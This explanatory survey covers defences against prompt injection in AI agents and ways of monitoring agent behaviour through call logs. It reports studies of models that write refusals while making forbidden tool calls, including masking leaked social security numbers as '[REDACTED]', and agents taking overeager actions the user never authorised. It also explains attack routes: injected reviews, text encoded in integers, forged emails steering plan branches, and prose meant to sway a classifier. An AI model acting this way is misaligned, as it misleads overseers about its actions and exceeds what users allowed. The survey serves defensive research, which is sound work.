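*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data. The label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both. For example, if Anya and Bo may read one message, and Bo and Chen may read another, only Bo may read a summary of both. If either message is untrusted, so is the summary.

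The model's context also has a label. Once an agent reads an untrusted email, its context becomes untrusted, and so does everything it writes afterwards. A policy that requires important calls to be trusted will then block all of them for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by hiding from the model only the data that would change the context's label. The model might see an email's date and sender but only variable names in place of the subject and body.

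If the agent needs to know something about a hidden value, it can send a question to a quarantined model along with a schema for the answer. FIDES then adds the answer's type to the answer's label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, with a Boolean (yes or no) lowest, an enum above it and free text at the top. A policy can therefore let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted text. For example, the agent can first ask whether an email contains a meeting request. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

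After removing cases that the AgentDojo benchmark misjudged, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. When there was no attack, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four suites. The ordinary agent completed 42% under similar policies and 84% with no policies. These figures provide little evidence about typed answers, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the tested version, as few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

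### Letting through only numbers and choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds its design around typed answers. The quarantined model may return four types of value to the privileged model, alone or combined in a list or an object: integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a decimal part), Booleans and enum values. Everything else stays in an opaque variable.

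Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to arrange coffee with Anya and she has just replied. The process has four steps:

1. Before the assistant runs, the developer writes a schema for what the quarantined model may report, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff.
2. The quarantined model reads Anya's email and fills in the schema.
3. The decoder enforces the schema with a mask, as it would for a tool call.
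4. The privileged model reads the handoff and decides what to do next.

The handoff might look like this:

```json
{
  "reply": "declined",
  "suggests_another_time": true,
  "suggested_slot": 37
}
```

The `reply` field accepts only "accepted", "declined" or "unclear", and `suggested_slot` is a number from a list of hours in the week. If someone has added an instruction to the email to forward an invoice, the handoff has no field that could hold it. Unlike CaMeL's program, the assistant's plan can change in response to the email. The assistant can check slot 37 against the user's calendar and either accept or propose another time.

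The software that enforces the schema has to be separate from the quarantined model, because an attacker may control everything that model writes. When the quarantined model's output fails validation, it is safer to tell the privileged model only that validation failed. In an ordinary call, it helps to tell the model which value was wrong, but quoting the rejected value here would expose the privileged model to the text that the schema was meant to keep out.

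*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that browse the web. Its system replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model any question about the content behind a placeholder and choose the answer's type when it asks, so nobody has to design a handoff in advance. On ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks with the system as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. No injections succeeded in a separate attack test.

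On a copy of the software-development site GitLab, agents couldn't answer questions such as which feature a user had requested, because the answer is text. Nikolić and colleagues let the user approve text in those cases, which made the tasks possible again but made security depend on the user's attention. The system must also identify which parts of a page are untrusted. A model that did this from the page's structure missed about 11% of the untrusted element groups on GitLab and 7% on Booking.com.

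### Three tests with and without types

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary version and a protected version of each of three agents. In the table, the ordinary version's percentage comes first, followed by the protected version's.

| Agent | Test tasks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 500 | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | 100 | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
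| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 180 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping agent looked for a product matching a user's description. The attack was a product review that claimed the item was a banned substance and told the agent to leave the page. In the protected version, the quarantined model read each review and returned two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The privileged model saw the number of reviews and the median of each score.

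The protected agent's slight advantage is three tasks out of 500, which is probably chance. It is also weak evidence that two scores can replace a review. The shopping benchmark had no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues generated some with GPT-4o, but the benchmark still scored the agent on whether the product matched the request. An agent that ignored the reviews might have done just as well.

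The calendar agent exchanged emails with another person to find a time for a meeting. The attacker replied by asking for the user's whole calendar, including private event descriptions, and the ordinary agent leaked some of it in 63 of 100 conversations. The protected agent received only a list of suggested times, each chosen from 63 one-hour slots. This restriction suits the task because a time is nearly all the agent needs from the other person's email.

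The bug-fixing agent worked on reports from real software projects. The attack was an instruction to create an unrelated file, and the ordinary agent nearly always followed it.

For all three agents, the 0% follows from the design more than from the tests, which used one fixed injection each. It means the attacker's instruction never reached the privileged model, but the tests didn't measure whether an attacker could mislead that model with false scores, times or line numbers.

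### Why the bug-fixing agent lost so much

Types cost the bug-fixing agent 42 of the 123 bugs it could otherwise fix. Its handoff was the most detailed of the three. The quarantined model read the report, explored the code and returned the following:

- one of 52 bug categories, such as "off-by-one bug" or "race condition"
- one of three sizes for the expected fix
- a list of suspicious pieces of code, each with a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles, such as "likely contains the bug"

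A planning model then wrote three possible plans, using only this handoff and a clean copy of the code. A quarantined judge with access to the bug report compared the plans and returned the number of the best one. The privileged model then tried to fix the bug using that plan and the handoff.

The handoff shows where the problem probably is but not what the software should do. Suppose a report explains that a calendar program leaves out an all-day event on its last day but should show it. The handoff might contain "boundary-related issue", a file and lines 40 to 62. The privileged model can inspect those lines, but it has to guess whether the last day should count. The original report included the answer, perhaps with an example and the expected output. Jacob and colleagues also attribute the loss to the importance of natural-language context in these tasks.

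The judge can recover a little of that context by rejecting plans based on a misreading of the report, but only if at least one of the three plans is right. Adding more fields might also help, but would require more design work. Jacob and colleagues had already needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs to arrive at this schema.

### How much an attacker can fit into an answer

Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't contain an instruction, because an instruction needs at least some free text. One way to test this is to count the bits each answer can carry. A field with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, and these maximums add up across fields.

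| What the privileged model receives | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 63 time slots | 63 | 6.0 |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 11 × 11 = 121 | 6.9 |
| A bug handoff with ten code regions | about $10^{104}$ | about 350 |
| 200 printable characters | $95^{200}$ | about 1,300 |

The bug handoff figure assumes a project with 2,000 files of up to 1,000 lines each. Each region then carries about 34 bits: 11 for the file, 20 for the first and last lines, and 3 for the role.

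The argument is strong for the two scores. A developer could list all 121 combinations and check how the agent responds to each, which is impossible with 200 characters of text. The developer also decides in advance what the numbers mean, so an attacker can choose the scores but can't make one mean "forward the invoice".

The argument is weaker for integers without a limit, which the general definition in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* permits. If 01 stands for A, 02 for B and so on, the number 160125 spells "PAY". With two digits per character, a 400-digit integer could hold the whole 200-character message. The attack would work only if the privileged model decoded the number and followed the resulting text, which seems unlikely when the number is supposed to be a price or a line number. But relying on this makes safety depend on the model's behaviour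 again, which the design was meant to avoid. A floating-point number with unlimited digits has the same problem.

An attacker can also encode a message in a long list, even if each item is harmless by itself. A list of 220 time slots can carry as much information as 200 characters. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent this. The same reasoning supports setting a minimum and maximum for every number, which the application should check itself in case the engine ignores them.

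Limiting each answer isn't enough if the agent can ask many questions, so *Trident* gives each task a budget in bits. A yes or no uses one bit, and a choice among $k$ categories uses $\log_2 k$. If an attacker could influence whether a query or a tool call succeeds, the result uses one bit from a second budget. With budgets of $\beta$ and $\sigma$ bits, the attacker can cause at most $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ different sequences of visible actions and replies, if the trusted inputs and the models' random choices are held fixed. The paper includes a computer-checked proof of this limit.

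The limit is loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for successes and failures, depending on the model. Even a total of 25 bits allows about 34 million sequences. The budgets were also set too high to stop any run, so *Trident* attributes its security results to the hidden text, the policies on tool calls and the user's review of risky actions.

### Misleading an agent with a valid answer

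Limiting the number of bits the assistant reads from an untrusted source limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how bad any of those outcomes can be. Suppose the user tells the mail assistant, "If my new provider has confirmed that it copied all my mail, close this account." The assistant needs only one bit from the provider's email, a yes or a no. An attacker who forges that email can change the answer from no to yes and cause the assistant to permanently close the account.

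*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses the term "branch steering" for cases where false data leads the agent to take a dangerous path already in its plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems in which one agent gives work to others, and finds that untrusted data can still affect which existing branch is followed, although it can't add new ones.

One remedy is to limit in advance what each branch may do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents operating a computer by limiting which websites they may contact and which values they may pass to tools. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 101 branch-steering tasks. For the mail assistant, the developer could require the user to confirm before any branch calls `delete_account`.

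An agent that combines information from many sources is harder to mislead if it uses the median. If a product has nine reviews and the quarantined model reads each one separately, a single malicious review can change only its own scores, and the median will usually move little. But an attacker who writes five of the nine can set the median to any score. Reading each item separately doesn't help when the agent has to pick one. Nikolić and colleagues found that a false answer about one GitLab issue or repository could make the agent act on the wrong one. They suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

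*Trident* combines typed answers with a gate and a user who approves unusual calls. The table compares it with other defences on ReplanInject, using GPT-4.1. The last column assumes that the user approves every request.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with user approval | 36.6% | 6.5% |
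| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% |

If the user instead rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attack succeeded against Trident or FIDES with approval. Trident asked for approval about once per run. It didn't do best with every model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 64.4% of tasks under attack, compared with 75.2% for FIDES with approval. The benchmark comes from the same paper as Trident. Trident is also expensive, at $0.10 to $0.24 per run compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an agent with no defence.

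Most successful attacks on Trident were on tasks where the email determined which actions the agent should take. If the user asks the agent to handle a caterer's requests and an attacker adds one, it can appear in a typed answer as just another request. The quarantined model has no reliable way to identify which requests the user would have wanted.

### Keeping the trusted parts trustworthy

An enum keeps injected instructions out only if attackers can't write its options. Suppose the mail assistant asks which of ten emails is the most urgent, and the developer uses the subject lines as the options. An attacker can then write an instruction in a subject line and get the quarantined model to select it, so the text reaches the privileged model as a valid enum value. The quarantined model should return the email's position in the list instead. The bug-fixing handoff similarly uses file numbers,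 which the software converts to file names using the trusted copy of the code.

Hidden text can also reach the privileged model during a later task. In the calendar agent, the meeting description stays in an opaque variable until the software writes it into the user's calendar. The privileged model can read that calendar, so when the user arranges another meeting, the model may read an instruction the attacker put in the description. To prevent this, *Trident* treats anything an agent wrote during an earlier task as untrusted.

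Schemas themselves must come from a trusted party, because whoever supplies one can weaken a model's refusals.

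## What a monitor can read from a record of calls

Some harmful calls break none of the developer's rules, so a gate lets them through. A monitor can still notice them if the agent's record contains the evidence. A log of typed calls shows what the agent did but usually not why. The agent's prose often gives a reason, but it can omit or contradict what the agent did.

### One episode in two logs

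Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to remind whoever hasn't answered a dinner invitation. Afterwards, the assistant writes this account:

> Bo and Chen hadn't answered, so I sent them both a reminder. I also archived the invitation thread to keep your inbox tidy.

Meanwhile, the application logs each call as it runs it:

```
18:02:11  send_mail     to="bo@example.com"    body="Can you make it to dinner on Friday?"  -> sent
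18:02:14  send_mail     to="chen@example.com"  body="Can you make it to dinner on Friday?"  -> timed out
18:02:45  send_mail     to="chen@example.com"  body="Can you make it to dinner on Friday?"  -> sent
18:02:47  archive_mail  message_id="8841"      -> archived
```

| Question | Prose account | Log of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the assistant write to? | Bo and Chen, with no addresses | `bo@example.com` and `chen@example.com` |
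| How often? | Probably once each | Once to Bo and twice to Chen, who may have received both messages |
| In what order? | Probably the reminders first | The exact order, with times |
| Why? | Bo and Chen hadn't answered, and the inbox needed tidying | No answer |

The model wrote the prose account, so the account can be false if the model is mistaken or hijacked. The application wrote the call log, which would be just as trustworthy if the application had written the same facts as sentences, such as "At 18:02:14, the assistant tried to email chen@example.com". Part of the call log's advantage therefore comes from the application writing it, not from its format.

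### Counting, searching and comparing

A short program can use typed calls to list every address the assistant has written to this month, count the messages to each, and flag any new address. A program reading the prose account would first have to work out that "sent them both a reminder" refers to two people, and it would still miss the third call.

In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured how much this kind of processing helps a reader. They asked two models questions about 12 long agent sessions, such as which files the agent had touched and how many turns it had taken. The models read the end of the raw log, a condensed log of the whole session, or a short summary that software had compiled from typed events. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 48% with the raw log, about 62% with the condensed log and 87% with the summary. The summaries totaled 57,000 tokens, compared with 779,000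 for the raw logs.

The gap between the raw log and the summary was widest for questions about the whole session. On the files question, the models scored 0.13 to 0.20 out of 1 with the raw log and about 1 with the summary. They did well with the raw log when asked for the user's latest request, which was usually near the end of the log.

These results probably overstate the benefit, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions to match fields in the summary. Also, the models could read only 100,000 characters of logs that typically ran to about 11 million, so they couldn't have counted everything. A program could answer such questions directly from the typed events, without a model.

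A program can still miscount when it tallies log entries. In these logs, several entries repeated the token usage of a single message, so adding them up inflated one session's total by a factor of 3.49. Similarly, counting the `send_mail` entries above suggests that Chen received two messages, although he may have received only one.

An unusual count is also weak evidence that something went wrong. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out that failing runs tend to be longer, so a detector can look accurate just by measuring length. A rule that always blamed the last step matched 67% to 96% of the labels without using the contents of the run. On failures where replaying the run confirmed the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such detectors to decide which runs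 a person should review first.

### What the calls leave out

A monitor can't tell from a log of typed calls why the assistant archived the invitation thread without being asked. If the developer forces calls without leaving room for reasoning, there may be no explanation to log. An explanation matters because some harmful actions look ordinary until the monitor knows the motive. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

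A program that counts and compares calls can't tell what a free-text field contains, and neither can a gate. Someone or something has to read the `body` to notice that a message to Anya contains the user's tax return.

### Why the prose is not enough

An agent can make a serious mistake and still write a perfect reply. For example, an agent that issues a refund without the required eligibility check can send the customer the same message as one that ran the check. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated support desk with 100 correct runs and 300 that each contained one planted fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply was identical to the one in the matching correct run.

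A model with 14 billion parameters then judged the runs. Given only the request and the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Eight fixed rules caught 150 of the 200 without using a model. They missed the 50 in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy.

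The step-checking judge was much worse at checking the reply. In 50 runs, the reply contained an invented promise, such as the cancellation of a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge caught one wording of the promise in all eight runs that used it, but caught the three other wordings in only one of 42 runs. It also did worse on natural mistakes, catching six of the 13 faulty episodes that automatic checks found when a model ran the support desk.

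An agent's text can also contradict its calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for sensitive work in areas such as medicine, finance and law, then made requests the models should refuse. Many requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and text patterns to identify refusals in the final reply. The test produced 17,420 data points, including those from harmless control requests.

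A monitor that treated a refusal as proof of safety would often be wrong about some models. In roughly 4,500 runs, the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. In 219 of them, the model still attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final text. Software was in place to block forbidden calls in a third of the runs, so not every attempt succeeded. With this prompt, 1.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals and 31.3% of DeepSeek V3.2's came with a forbidden call. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, the figure for GPT-5.2 was 79.3%.

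The final text came after the calls, so in some of these cases the model could have fetched private data, recognised the problem and then refused to reveal it. That is better than leaking the data, but the query has already run. Other cases are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its text while putting the real values, including social security numbers, into the call's arguments.

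Cartagena and Teixeira also tested whether blocking forbidden calls led models to attempt fewer of them. With a neutral prompt, blocking reduced leaks of personal data into replies by 6 to 31 percentage points but had no detectable effect on attempts. The test could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points. It was also poorly suited to detecting deterrence, because a model received no sign of the blocking until it attempted a forbidden call, and that attempt alone was enough to count the run as unsafe. Whether or not blocking deters attempts, a gate should log the calls it blocks, because a blocked attempt may be the first sign that someone has hijacked the agent.

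In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked whether refusals in ordinary chat predict what a model does when it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: one for chat, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. The last two columns below show how often a harmful request that the model refused in chat led to an unsafe call.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, ordinary prompt | Unsafe call, added pressure |
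|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen3-14B was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe call in separate runs with tools. Because the runs were separate, the table doesn't show models contradicting themselves within one log. The prompts in the tool runs were also worded differently, naming particular tools, which could explain part of the gap.

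An unsafe call in this test could fit its schema, so the detection rules had to inspect the values. They flagged, for example, an approval field that contained `skip_approval` and a search for "private student identifiers". A monitor that checked only tool names and field types would have missed both.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, looked for contradictions between a model's text and its tool calls in the same turn, and tested whether training on text refusals also reduces harmful tool calls. They gave seven open models a tool for reading web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a link. When the models called the tool, they also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time.

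Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and the models still called the tool for at least 94.9% of benign requests. The other four runs were inconclusive because one model made noticeably fewer benign calls, two stopped making any, and one produced repeated tool-call tokens. The experiment suggests that refusal training can carry over to calls, but it used only one training recipe and one random seed per model, and it does not show that the effect is reliable.

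The same study shows why a monitor shouldn't read only the calls. Mistral-7B called the tool for 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly without opening the page.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a monitor that reads the agent's calls but not its prose. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether risky actions may run, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Claude Code can read files and edit the current project without this check, but shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier is a language model that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the tool results, the agent's prose and its descriptions of the calls.

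Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed to it. It removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't need the file's contents to recognise that the user never asked for this.

Anthropic also found that adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. When the classifier saw only the calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions the user had plainly requested. In the dinner example, a monitor needs the user's request to see that the reminders were authorised and the archiving wasn't.

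If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell without the tool results whether the agent found the job's name there or made it up.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
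|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the change's history.

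Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with human approvers. During a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt that contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

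The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. But ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many don't read them closely either. The study compares a model with people, so it can't show how much removing the agent's prose contributed.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about the code repository, such as its current state and whether it is public. This was its main response to synthetic attacks supplied by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For example, `git reset --hard` can discard uncommitted changes, but the classifier can't tell from the command alone whether there are any.

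OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex, whose reviewing model typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and none against three Claude models with auto mode. But the success rates already differed without a reviewer, at 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 0.09% for the Claude models, so the test can't show which reviewer has the better input.

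Auto mode also doesn't test tight schemas, because many of the calls contain a shell command in a free-text field. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat a chain of commands as one action and, if the agent writes a script and runs it, to judge what the script does. Simple approval rules work poorly for these calls. For example, OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`, which permits almost anything.

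### An experiment that would compare the formats

No published experiment appears to have given one monitor the same episodes in prose and as typed calls, then compared how much misbehaviour it caught. Pakhomov and Nijkamp came closest, but they tested whether models could answer factual questions, and their raw logs were already in JSON.

Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, had a model convert agent actions into typed records, with fields such as the recipient, the data and the purpose, and then applied fixed rules to those records. On actions the rules covered, this method scored higher than language models that judged the actions directly. But the study changed both the record and how it was judged. Two standard rule-learning methods also used the typed records and did worse, so the format alone can't explain the result.

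*PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a model that checks coding agents, giving it the same policy in prose and in JSON. Accuracy was 6.1 points higher with prose, but JSON produced fewer false alarms (1.3% compared with 3.0%). This suggests that format can affect a model's judgement, but the test changed only the format of the rules, not that of the log. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* compares monitors that see only tool calls, only the agent's other text, or both, so the monitors differ in the information they receive as well as its form.

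A direct comparison could work as follows:

1. Collect harmful episodes from one agent, and pair each with a harmless episode that differs in a single step.
2. Have software write two logs of every episode from the same call records, one typed and one in plain sentences, with all the same values.
3. Show the logs to the same monitor, with the same instructions, in separate sessions.
4. Adjust the monitor's threshold so that both formats produce the same rate of false alarms, then compare how many harmful episodes it catches.

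The best format may depend on the type of problem, so the episodes should include duplicate messages, steps in the wrong order, harmful text inside `body` and actions that nobody requested. If the monitor's verdict differed between formats on 15% of the harmful episodes, a test with about 470 harmful episodes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in the share the monitor catches.

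The experiment should also include the agent's own account as a third log. If the monitor did equally well with both software-written logs but worse with the agent's account, the benefit would come from having software keep the record, and developers could choose whichever format their reviewers find easier to read.
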